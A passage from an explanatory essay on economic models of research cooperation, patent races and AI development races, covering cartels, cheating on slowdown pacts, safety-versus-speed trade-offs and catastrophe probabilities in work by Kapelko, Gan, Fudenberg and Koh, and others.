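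Members can promise by contract to share their ideas, but a firm can't easily prove that its partner has withheld one. Atallah describes one remedy from work by Pérez-Castrillo and Sandonís, a penalty for failing to disclose. The penalty has to be large enough to deter a firm that might not be caught. If withholding an idea is worth $10 million and the other members detect the withholding one time in four, the penalty must exceed $40 million.

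Partners can also agree in advance on what each will study, so that missing results are easier to notice. The US Department of Commerce estimated that reaching such an agreement takes at least a year. Public funders can make sharing a condition of support, as the European program ESPRIT did. Eureka, another European program, required cooperation but not sharing. Joint laboratories probably make it harder to hide findings, but a company can still keep its own ideas out of the laboratory.

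### Shared capability work

Applied to AI, these models suggest that developers who shared capability findings and planned their research together would advance faster than they would as rivals, unless they also agreed to slow down. They would no longer limit their research for fear of helping each other, and they could stop paying for duplicate training runs and spend the savings on more experiments. Brunner and colleagues note that a research budget can also represent researchers' time or laboratory capacity, and a limited supply of AI chips would work in much the same way.

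In these models, research slows when firms share their findings but choose their research effort separately. Sharing capability findings in this way would be an unreliable means of slowing AI research. The models assume that firms start with the same knowledge, but real developers would begin by sharing methods their partners lack, so the weaker ones would catch up quickly before any slowdown took effect. The models also leave out any special reward for being first.

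The results on exclusion and competing ventures also apply to AI developers. A leading developer would have little reason to share its methods with a much smaller one. If the industry split into two secretive alliances, capability research could move faster than under a single venture.

Faster progress isn't necessarily a benefit when the technology is dangerous. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, models developers racing to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. They can cooperate by sharing computing power, data and designs. Cooperation makes their projects more valuable, so they release the technology sooner and have less time for safety research. The chance that a release is safe is

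1 − e<sup>−λτ</sup>

where τ (tau) is the time available for safety research and λ (lambda) is the speed at which that research makes progress.

For example, if λ is 0.2 per year and developers have five years, the chance of a safe release is about 63 percent. If cooperation brings the release forward by a year, that chance falls to 55 percent. If an unsafe release would do $100 billion of damage, the earlier release raises the expected damage by about $8 billion. Developers ignore the part of this increase that falls on others.

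Kapelko proposes an intermediary, the matchmaker, that would arrange the cooperation and charge a fee, known as a Pigouvian tax, to cover the added damage. The fee would fund research on making AI systems behave as intended. Participation would be voluntary, and the matchmaker would exclude developers from future deals if they were caught making deals without its knowledge.

The plan works only if the fee is lower than both the gain from cooperating and what it would cost developers to arrange a deal themselves. Kapelko expects both conditions to hold comfortably for large developers, but he doesn't estimate the amounts. The fee rises in proportion to the possible damage, while the gain from cooperation does not. In the example, developers would have to gain more than $8 billion from cooperating. If the possible damage were $10 trillion, they would have to gain more than $800 billion. They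 would probably make no deal at that price, which would prevent the added danger but leave the matchmaker with no money for safety research.

### Shared safety work

A developer that helps a rival avoid a disaster may be protecting itself too. Suppose a disaster caused by either of two developers would cost each of them $10 billion, and a finding lowers the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points at any developer that uses it. If the developer that makes the finding keeps it private, it avoids an expected loss of $10 million. If it shares the finding, it avoids an expected loss of $20 million, because its rival's systems also become safer.

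A developer in this position has more reason to do safety work when it can share the results. Each developer could still free ride on the other, because the finding is worth $40 million to the two together but neither would pay more than $20 million for it alone. An agreement on how much safety work each will do would therefore help. Even with an agreement, the developers could do too little, since they would ignore harm to everyone else.

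Exclusion and secrecy also make less sense in this case. A leading developer would want a small competitor to have the finding if that competitor could cause a disaster that harmed both. For the same reason, the developer would welcome leaks to outsiders, which discourage sharing in Atallah's model.

But some safety work makes a product more reliable or helps a developer win cautious customers, rather than protecting everyone. This work is closer to ordinary product improvement, so the 1992 model is a better guide to it. If developers shared it without agreeing on how much effort each would put in, each would have less reason to do it.

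### Safety findings that also raise capability

Findings that improve both safety and capability are the hardest to classify. Kapelko gives the example of interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, which may reveal dangerous behavior but may also help developers build stronger models. Methods for detecting attempts to bypass a model's safeguards can also help people design such attempts.

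Developers are likely to withhold some of these findings when they should share them, and to share others when they shouldn't. In the disaster example, sharing is worth an additional $10 million to the developer that made the finding. The developer will keep the finding private if that gives it a commercial advantage worth more than $10 million, even if sharing would prevent far greater harm to the public. But if it has a joint venture with its rivals that also covers capability research, the members may share the finding because it improves all their products, even if it brings dangerous systems closer.

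Kapelko's formula for a safe release gives a rough test of whether sharing such a finding makes the public safer. The chance of a safe release depends on the speed of safety research (λ) times the time available (τ), so sharing helps if it speeds up the research by a larger factor than it shortens the time. If a finding makes safety research 20 percent faster and cuts the time available from five years to four and a half, the chance of a safe release rises from 63 to 66 percent. If it made safety research only 10 percent faster, the chance would fall slightly. The test leaves out the benefits of having AI sooner.

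In Kapelko's model, part of the spending on safety speeds up capability instead. If that share exceeds a threshold, no amount of additional funding can make safety research finish before dangerous systems arrive. The threshold is higher when dangerous systems are further off and lower when more safety work remains. In a stricter version, where safety knowledge has to build up over time, very large budgets are counterproductive even if only a small share of the money speeds up capability. These results follow from the assumption that capability speeds up in direct proportion to the amount of safety money that ends up advancing it. Kapelko has not fitted the model to data, so it gives no usable figure for the threshold.

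Kapelko would have the matchmaker fund only projects whose results correlate weakly with general capability, using a measure that Ren and colleagues developed in 2024. He acknowledges that there is no agreed way to apply such a screen to interpretability. Developers could use a similar screen to decide what to share. Reports of dangerous behavior would probably pass more easily than new training methods, though a competitor can learn how to improve its model even from a report of a failure.

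## Models of winner-take-all research races

In a winner-take-all race, a firm that speeds up lowers its rivals' chance of getting anything, whereas in the models described so far, several firms can profit from research at the same time. Economists built the standard models of such races around 1980, with patents in mind.

### Paying up front or year by year

Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) models identical firms competing for one invention. Each firm makes a single payment at the start, and a larger payment gives it a higher hazard rate (a greater chance per year of making the discovery). The first to succeed gets the whole prize. Dasgupta and Stiglitz published a similar model in 1980. Lee and Wilde's *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (1980) changes one assumption in Loury's model so that firms pay for research continuously until one of them wins.

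Having firms pay year by year instead of up front reverses the effect of an additional rival on each firm's effort. When firms pay up front, a new rival lowers the chance that the payment will earn anything, so each firm spends less. When they pay year by year, a new rival shortens the race, so a firm that works faster pays the higher rate for less time. The new rival also makes staying in the race worth less, since someone else may win first, and this gives each firm more reason to hurry.

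Suppose the prize is worth $100 million, the interest rate is 10 percent a year, and a hazard rate of h costs $50h² million, either once or every year.

| Number of firms | Hazard rate per firm (paid up front) | Expected wait | Cost per firm | Hazard rate per firm (paid yearly) | Expected wait | Expected total cost per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 years | $12.4 million | 0.70 | 0.72 years | $17.4 million |
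| 3 | 0.46 | 0.72 years | $10.7 million | 0.81 | 0.41 years | $13.5 million |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.51 years | $7.7 million | 0.89 | 0.22 years | $8.9 million |

In both cases, the discovery comes sooner when more firms compete. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, warns that the two results conflict less than they seem to, because one is about a single payment and the other is about a yearly rate of spending. In the example, each firm's total cost falls as rivals enter, whether it pays once or every year.

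Real laboratories have both upfront costs, such as equipment, and ongoing costs, such as salaries. Vickers combined the two types of cost in one model and found that the effect of adding rivals could be positive or negative. AI developers are also in a mixed position, because they commit money to data centers years ahead but can reassign researchers and computing power at short notice.

These races can waste money. Loury found that too many firms enter, and that each spends more than is best for the group because it ignores the harm to its rivals' chances. In Dasgupta and Stiglitz's model, however, the number of firms could be higher or lower than a public planner would choose.

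### A race between two firms

The version with yearly costs is better suited to studying a slowdown, because firms can change their pace during the race. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, derive a firm's expected payoff by treating its place in the race as an asset. Let P be the value of that place, V the prize, r the interest rate, h the firm's hazard rate, c(h) its yearly cost, and k its rival's hazard rate. Each year the firm pays c(h). It has a chance h of exchanging its place for the prize and a chance k of losing its place because the rival wins. The return on the asset is therefore

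rP = −c(h) + h(V − P) − kP

and solving for P gives

P = [hV − c(h)] / (r + h + k)

The firm raises h until the cost of a little more speed equals what success would add, which is the prize minus the value of the place it gives up. With the numbers above, this condition is 100h = 100 − P, with P in millions of dollars. If both firms choose the same h, it becomes

3h² − 1.8h − 0.2 = 0

and h is about 0.70. This is the racing equilibrium. A lone firm working at that rate would have about an even chance of success within a year, and two firms expect the first success after 1/(2h), or about 0.72 years. Each spends $24.2 million a year, and its place in the race is worth $30.4 million.

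Firms that choose their effort together also count what one firm's success costs the other, which is the other's place in the race. The condition is then 100h = 100 − 2P, which becomes

h² + 0.1h − 0.1 = 0

and h is about 0.27. At this joint optimum, the expected wait is about 1.85 years. Each firm spends only $3.6 million a year, and its expected payoff rises to $36.5 million.

The threat of losing the prize to the rival accounts for about 0.34 of this gap of 0.43, or four fifths. If each firm could collect its own $100 million prize even after the other succeeded, that threat would disappear and each would choose a hazard rate of 0.36. The rest of the gap arises because firms acting together need only one discovery and can count on either laboratory to make it.

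The pact is good for the public if the discovery is worth no more to society than the prize. But inventions often benefit people who never pay the inventor. In the example, if the discovery is worth more than about $236 million to society, the public does better with the race, even though the firms waste money on it. (This ignores any danger from the research.)

If one firm alone cuts its hazard rate from 0.70 to 0.27, the model predicts that the other will cut its own to 0.57. Restraint by one firm thus leads to a little restraint by the other, whereas in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model with low leakage, a firm does more research when its rival does less. If firms instead paid their costs up front, the other firm would hardly change its effort.

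### The gain from secretly breaking the pact

A hazard rate of 0.57 is also the best choice for a firm that cheats on a joint slowdown. If its rival keeps to 0.27, the cheater raises its expected payoff from $36.5 million to $43.3 million. It wins about two times in three, and its rival's expected payoff falls to $24.9 million.

Members of a price cartel are also tempted to cheat, but their cheating is usually harder to hide. In the price cartel example from the first section, a member that cheats pushes the market price down from $70 to $62.50. The other member sees the lower price and can respond by increasing its own output. Cheaters can offer secret discounts, but their customers may tell a competitor.

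A laboratory can increase its effort without dealing with anyone outside. Its success arrives all at once, and an early success is weak evidence of cheating because honest firms also get lucky. Suppose a firm thinks its rival is equally likely to be honest or cheating, and that an honest rival has a 21 percent chance of winning within a year and a cheating one a 38 percent chance. If the rival wins in the first year, the firm has already lost the prize, yet its suspicion should rise only from 50 to about 65 percent.

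Progress before the final success is also hard to observe. In *Preemption Games with Private Information*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) studied races in which each firm's progress is secret and changes at random. They found that stronger patent rights would not necessarily lead firms to disclose more.

The speed of detection matters more in a race than in a price cartel. Suppose a firm cheats until its rival finds out, after which both race openly. In the example, the pact deters cheating only if detection takes less than about 11 months on average. Even with an average delay of 11 months, there is about a 45 percent chance that the race would end before the rival found out, when nobody could punish the cheater. The cartel in the price example would survive an average delay of almost nine years, if its profits are yearly and the interest rate is the same.

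The two markets are invented, so the exact ratio means little, but the difference has a general cause. A price cartel can last as long as its market does, so a cheater risks losing its share of the extra profit in every later year. A race ends with the first success, so a cheater has much less to lose.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, raised the same problem in January 2026, when he said that he would prefer a joint slowdown but that it would be very hard to make one enforceable (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). *Racing to Ruin*, the paper that quotes him, adds a shared risk of disaster to its model of the race. In that model, firms may race forever if each learns too slowly that the other has stopped.

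### Why a cheater keeps its lead

The calculation above assumes that the cheating firm has no lead once the honest one discovers the cheating. This is because, in Loury's model and in Lee and Wilde's, a firm's chance of success depends only on its current effort, so a laboratory with ten years of experience is no closer to the invention than one that opened yesterday. Vickers remarks that these are not, strictly speaking, models of races, because past effort makes no difference.

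Grossman and Shapiro add a single intermediate step. A firm has to complete two stages of equal difficulty, which they compare to research and development, and each firm can see which stage the other has reached. They show that the leader always works harder than the follower, and that both speed up if the follower catches up. Applying their equations to the same prize and costs, with the yearly cost now buying progress through one stage at a time, gives these results:

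| State of the race | Hazard rate for the current stage | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms in the first stage | 0.35 each | $18.0 million each |
| One firm ahead | Leader 0.47, follower 0.25 | Leader $53.1 million, follower $5.5 million |
| Both firms in the second stage | 0.70 each | $30.4 million each |

A firm that secretly completed the first stage while in a pact would be in the leader's position. If its rival then exposed it and both returned to open competition, the cheater's prospects would still be worth almost ten times as much as the rival's. In the price cartel example, the two firms would be equals again as soon as the agreement broke down, but a cheater in research would keep what it had learned, and a promise to stop using it would be hard to check.

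The leader could instead sell its knowledge to the follower. In the example, catching up is worth $24.9 million to the follower and costs the leader $22.7 million, so they could agree on a price between those amounts. This would repair the damage to the follower, but both firms would then work at a hazard rate of 0.70. Sharing intermediate results can therefore speed up a race, even when the firms set their effort separately.

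### Leapfrogging and firms that give up

A lead can also end the competition. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) analyzes two firms whose chances of success rise with experience, in a field where research would be profitable for one of them but not for both. If the follower cannot overtake the leader, even a tiny head start makes the follower drop out. The leader will be the first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile whatever its rival does, and the follower would then have to quit at a loss. The follower therefore does better not to start, even if its chance of winning is almost as good.

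Competition survives when the follower can leapfrog the leader. A follower that gets lucky and makes a preliminary discovery first becomes the favorite, and its rival may then be the one to quit. A follower can also catch up by working harder in secret, before the leader responds. In the version with delayed information, which Vickers summarizes, a firm two or more steps behind drops out, while a firm one step behind sometimes keeps going. Firms that are level near the end of the race compete at full effort.

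Fudenberg and colleagues found that as the delay in observing rivals shrinks toward zero, even a small lead becomes decisive. Under a pacing agreement, the checks that would expose cheating would also let the leader see when a follower was catching up, which could discourage followers from competing if the agreement ended. Leading developers may therefore gain more from such checks than the others.

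Christopher Harris and Vickers examined how large a lead has to be before the rival gives up. In their model, two firms take turns spending money to move toward a finish line, and each sees the other's moves. Usually one firm proceeds as though it had no competitor, and it isn't always the one closer to the finish. The outcome also depends on how much each firm values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it does research. For example, suppose progress grows with the square root of spending, the firms are equally patient, and they move in quick succession. A firm that values the prize four times as much as its rival will then win unless it starts more than twice as far from the finish.

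They also studied a race in which one firm wants only to stop the other from winning. If this defender is in a strong enough position, neither firm does research, because the challenger knows that the defender would match its efforts. A developer that wanted only to prevent a less careful rival from reaching a breakthrough first would be such a defender. Two such developers might hold back without an agreement, but each would have to see the other's progress and believe that the other had no wish to win. The result does not apply to an AI developer that also wants the profits from a breakthrough.

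In the standard models, each firm's luck is independent of its rivals'. Vickers found that fewer firms stay active when their uncertainties are more closely related. If all AI developers were scaling up the same type of model, a follower would have little hope of a lucky breakthrough, but a follower using a different method would have more reason to continue.

### Are AI markets winner-take-all?

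All these results depend on how much the winner gets. Suppose the $100 million in the two-firm race is divided between the winner and the loser, and the firms still choose their effort separately and pay year by year.

| Winner's share of the reward | Hazard rate per firm | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0.70 | 0.72 years |
| 90 percent | 0.57 | 0.87 years |
| 75 percent | 0.39 | 1.27 years |
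| 64 percent | 0.27 | 1.85 years |
| 50 percent | 0.15 | 3.28 years |

The jointly optimal pace is 0.27 in every row, because dividing the reward differently does not change its total. If the winner gets about 64 percent of the reward, competing firms already work at that pace and have nothing to gain from a pact. If the winner gets less, each firm leaves too much of the work to the other, and a research cartel would speed up research. The winner's share plays a similar role to leakage in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model. The exact threshold depends on the invented numbers.

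So far, AI has not looked like a contest with one winner. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each had the highest-ranked model at some point since 2023, and the companies that lost first place kept selling their services. Nobody holds a patent that stops others from building a general-purpose AI model. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months, which limits how long a leader can charge more for a better model.

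But changes of leadership alone do not settle the question, because firms in a race with several stages can overtake each other many times before one takes everything. Vickers finds that firms compete hardest when they are close together, as do Grossman and Shapiro. Frequent changes of leadership could therefore mean either that the prize is small and temporary or that every firm still has a chance at a large one.

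Vickers offers another explanation in his analysis of successive patent races, where the lead changes hands if the follower has more to gain from the next invention than the leader does. In the market from the price cartel example, the leader's unit cost is $40, and we can suppose that the next invention would lower the winner's unit cost to $30. Under Cournot competition, a follower with a unit cost of $44 gains slightly more from winning than the leader does, about $515 compared with $506. If the follower's unit cost is $50, the leader gains more. If the firms instead compete on price and sell identical products, the leader has more to gain in both cases.

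By this reasoning, repeated changes of leadership suggest that AI developers have stayed close together and that competition between them has been less fierce than in the Bertrand model. This evidence is only indirect, because luck in research, access to chips and willingness to spend can also change the order. A better test would be how much revenue a developer gains when it takes the lead and how much it keeps after losing it. Rankings of AI models don't measure this, because customers may stay with a supplier whose model is slightly worse. Gan's model of AI developers also includes a prize they compete for, but Gan assumes its size rather than estimating it from market data.

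The single-prize model may fit a later stage of AI development better than the current one. If a developer pulled ahead because its AI systems sped up its own research, as Buck and Anders think possible, followers might never catch up. Developers who expect this may treat each new AI model as a step toward the final prize, even if it gives them only a temporary advantage. Because their effort depends on the reward they expect, they could race as hard as firms in a winner-take-all contest and still end up sharing the market.

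## Models of AI races in which every firm bears the risk of speed

The older race models leave out danger from the research. If faster research raises the chance of a disaster that would wipe out every firm, a firm that speeds up also puts its own profits at risk. This gives firms a reason to slow down beyond saving money on research. That reason may not be enough, because a firm that slows down alone removes only part of the danger and falls behind its rivals.

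### An early model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

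Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that lowers its safety slightly, by ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But it also adds a risk of ε in the one case out of n in which it would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. The gain and the loss balance when

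s = μ / en

Teams choose complete safety if μ, the importance of skill, is at least en, the level of enmity multiplied by the number of teams. More teams and more enmity therefore lead to fewer precautions. When skill matters more, a team gains less by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. If μ is 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

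| Teams and enmity | Nobody's skill is known | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone's skill is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Disaster is least likely when teams know nobody's skill, including their own. When skill is public, a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay in front, while a leader that is far ahead can be careful. More teams usually mean more danger, but if teams know only their own skill, enmity is 0.5 and μ is 5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 3 to 1.3 percent. This is because only unskilled teams take risks in that case, and an unskilled team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

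The model does not include time. Each team makes a single decision and cannot respond to the others, and waiting doesn't make anyone safer. The model explains why rivals would skimp on safety, but not how long a slowdown should last or whether the teams would keep to it.

### Why firms might race at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models firms that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

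There is also a critical number of firms above which they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

For example, suppose that AGI has a 40 percent chance of earning the winner $100 billion and otherwise causes a catastrophe that costs each of two firms $100 billion. The winner expects to lose $20 billion. A firm that drops out still faces its rival's AGI and expects to lose $60 billion. If it stays in and has an even chance of winning, it expects to lose only $40 billion. Both firms therefore race, and an agreement to stop would save each of them an expected $40 billion.

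This result gives a reason to take developers' warnings about AI seriously, since warning about AI is consistent with building it. It also means that developers can call for common rules out of self-interest. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that such rules may appeal to firms because they reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. When there are few firms, extra resources can support more safety work and lower the risk. Limits on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a market with few firms, though they may reduce it in a market with many.

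### What a month of delay is worth

In another working paper, Gan models a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three developers chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research. If all three choose 50 percent, with another 5 percent for safety, the period lasts 18 months.

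In the model, a powerful AI system is dangerous for as long as it exists, and training a stronger one adds further risk because nobody yet knows its properties. Knowledge from safety research reduces both risks, and a year of research lowers the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Delay therefore exposes developers to danger for longer, but they know more about safety when they reach each new level of capability.

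Gan adds up the monthly hazards over the whole period to get a cumulative hazard H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−H</sup>, so an H of 1.39 corresponds to 75 percent. The value of a month is how much one more month of delay lowers H.

To see what the three developers would give up for that month, suppose each has a business worth $100 billion and a chance at a $300 billion prize for commercial leadership. (The dollar amounts are invented, but their ratio is Gan's.) When the three are level, each has a one-in-three chance of the prize and expects $200 billion in total. A catastrophe at any one of them leaves all three with nothing.

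A month's delay under a common rule doesn't change any developer's chance of winning. The developers lose only by waiting longer for the money, a loss that Gan sets at 0.25 percent (0.0025) a month. As a group, they therefore accept the delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025.

A developer that delays alone also loses ground to its rivals. Its chance of the prize falls from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent, which costs it $5 billion, or 2.5 percent of what it expected. Including the cost of waiting, a month's delay costs it 2.75 percent. The delay removes only the danger from its own research, which is a third of the total, so it is worthwhile only if the value of a month is at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent.

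In general, developers acting together accept a month's delay if its value is at least r, the cost of waiting. A racing developer accepts it only if the value is at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of developers and π (pi) is the prize's share of everything at stake, which is one half here. The contest sensitivity κ (kappa) measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning. At Gan's value of 0.075, a lead of one year multiplies a developer's odds against each rival by 2.5.

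For example, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. The group would accept a month's delay that lowered it to 74.9 percent, but a racing developer would accept the delay only if it lowered the chance to 72.8 percent or lower.

### Racing compared with a common rule

The gap between the hurdles leads to very different speeds:

| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
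|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Even with a research share of only 0.06 percent, the period ends after less than six years because computing power in the model doubles every six months whatever the developers do. By the end, they have nearly 3,000 times as much as at the start. This is a strong assumption, since developers that expected to do almost no capability research for years might not keep buying chips at that rate. A real slowdown on these terms could therefore last much longer.

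Gan's payoff formula also shows how much the developers would gain from a rule and how tempting it would be to break it. With the dollar amounts above, it gives these expected values at the start of the period:

| What the three developers do | Expected value | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All race | $48 billion each | 75% |
| All keep to the common rule | $159 billion each | 6% |
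| One secretly races and two keep to the rule | $224 billion for the cheater, $54 billion for each of the others | 39% |
| One slows down to 0.06% openly and two respond | $38 billion for the one that slows, $102 billion for each of the others | 57% |

The rule more than triples each developer's expected payoff, almost entirely because each is more likely to survive. But a developer that trusts the other two to comply can expect another $65 billion from cheating. That developer would still cheat, even though doing so raises its own risk of catastrophe from 6 to 39 percent.

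These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI development, and assumed many of the other inputs. He set κ so that racing developers would choose to put half their computing power into research. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ produces that choice. Gan used an AI model to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulations, and says he checked its output.

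The common rule is a joint optimum, so it is best for the developers but not necessarily for the public.

### How much of the speed comes from the contest

Developers go faster when racing than under the common rule because they compete for the prize and because each ignores the danger that its speed creates for the others. Gan measures the importance of each cause by removing it from the model.

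Without the contest, the developers would put only 0.33 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent. This change closes about 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each developer instead first takes full account of the danger from its own research while still competing for the prize, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterward closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65 percent of the gap.

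The order matters because the two causes multiply each other's effects. Either cause alone would produce a fairly slow race, but a developer that counts only a third of the danger needs three times as much safety to accept any given loss, including the loss of the prize.

The contest's large share also results partly from how Gan set up the calculation. He assumes that developers put half of their computing power into research at such high risk. Ignored danger and losses from waiting explain a hurdle of only 0.75 percent, so the contest has to account for the rest.

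If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a racing developer's hurdle falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent, still about seven times the group's. The common rule lowers the probability to just under 4 percent, and the period would last about 48 months by Gan's formula for arrival dates. The contest now closes 69 percent of the gap if it goes first and 20 percent if it goes second, an average of 44 percent. Making first place less valuable would therefore do less to slow developers when the probability of catastrophe is lower.

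If the probability at full speed is only 10 percent, the value of a month at a research share of 50 percent is 0.63 percent, so developers would choose a faster pace even with no prize to win. They would still gain from slowing down together. The value of a month is proportional to the cumulative hazard, so it falls below 0.25 percent when the probability is below about 4 percent. Developers would then have no financial reason to agree on a slower pace, even if the public did. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median probabilities of 5 to 10 percent, although these were not estimates for his scenario.

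### More developers, and one that holds back

Adding developers speeds up the race in Gan's main calculation. Two developers put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research and face a 53 percent probability of catastrophe. With four or five developers, the research share rises to 95 percent, the model's maximum, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 81 percent.

This calculation assumes that a fourth developer adds no danger at a given speed, so the same total is divided among more developers and each takes a smaller share into account. In practice, another laboratory training powerful models would probably add to the danger. When Gan instead assigns each developer a fixed amount of danger, the pressure to race is strongest with three developers and declines slightly after that, though total risk still rises with each new developer, up to the five he tested. More competitors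 are therefore a reason for concern under both assumptions, but they do not always make each developer race harder.

One developer acting alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If it cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That drop is 27 percent of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three developers. The developer that holds back also gives up nearly all its chance of winning the prize. In the dollar example, its expected value falls by about a fifth, while its rivals' more than doubles.

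### Why publishing everything would slow this race

Gan found that developers would slow down to the same pace as under a common rule if each published all its capability findings immediately, even though publication normally helps everyone advance. They would slow down because every discovery would reach all three developers at once, so none could get ahead and each would have a one-in-three chance of the prize whatever it did.

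Publication also removes the other reason for racing. When findings are private, a developer that speeds up gets the whole benefit of its earlier arrival and creates a third of the total danger. When findings are public, its extra research moves all three developers forward, but only by a third as much as if all of them had worked harder. It then gets a third of the benefit of speed and a third of the danger, so it weighs benefit against danger as the group would. The free riding that makes joint ventures less innovative is useful here.

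The result holds only if every finding is published immediately. If findings come out six months late, a developer can still gain a six-month lead, which raises its chance of winning the prize from 33 to about 44 percent against two evenly matched rivals. Keeping research private has a similar effect. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the findings without slowing down.

Two further assumptions look doubtful for AI. The model holds the number of developers fixed, although free access to the best methods would make it easier for new ones to enter. It also assumes that all developers are equally capable once they share their findings. The study of 809 language models found that most of the recent improvement at the frontier came from larger training runs, so a developer with more chips could stay ahead even if its methods were public. In that case, publication would weaken the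 contest but not end it. Gan interprets the danger as AI escaping its developers' control, so the model also leaves out the harm people might do with the published methods.

### A safety threshold that rises over time

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change their speed at any time and see what the other is doing. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1, where 1 is the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the most capable AI model is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard that stays constant or grows with the distance above the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If development pauses above the threshold, the danger lasts until the threshold catches up.

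A firm's profit rises by α (alpha) for each unit its own capability improves and falls by a smaller amount, β, for each unit its rival's improves. (This β is unrelated to the spillover in earlier sections.) If both firms advance only as fast as safety does instead of racing, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β) and avoids the hazard. If one firm slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gives up more, (1 − g)α. These two amounts are the boundaries between the possible outcomes.

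Suppose a firm's profit rises by about 12 percent with a year of its own progress at top speed and falls by 6 percent with a year of its rival's progress, and safety advances at half the top speed. Suppose also that the discount rate is 10 percent and the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold.

| Hazard above the threshold | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|
| Less than 3 percent a year | Racing |
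| 3 to 6 percent a year | Racing or pacing |
| More than 6 percent a year | Pacing |

When the hazard is 4 percent, pacing is worth 14.3 times current annual profit to each firm, and racing is worth 12.5 times. Both firms prefer pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race does best to race too. An agreement could help here just by changing what each firm expects, without a court or regulator to enforce it. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either one stops pacing.

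When the hazard is below 3 percent a year, no agreement between the firms would last, because each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Even a hazard of 2 percent a year adds up to a probability of about 45 percent over 30 years. The firms accept this danger because progress is worth more to them than the profits they expect to lose, and they don't count anyone else's losses. In this range, a government would have to impose a slower pace.

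An agreement can also come too late. If capability is already far above the threshold, the firms would have to wait a long time for safety to catch up, and during the wait they would still be in danger and would not grow. With a hazard of 4 percent, two firms at the same level will pause only if the wait is shorter than about two years. Otherwise they keep racing, even in the region where pacing is an equilibrium.

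Cooperation between the firms is not always safe either. Fudenberg and Koh found cases in which both firms would earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. Like a research cartel, such an arrangement serves the firms' profits, and it is safe only to the extent that safety is profitable.

### Hidden capabilities

AI developers often use an AI system internally before they release it. In another version of their model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's progress becomes visible to its rival only after a fixed lag, when the firm deploys the result. A firm that breaks the agreement can then race undetected for the whole lag. Once its rival starts to race too, the cheater keeps its lead and the resulting extra profit until disaster strikes.

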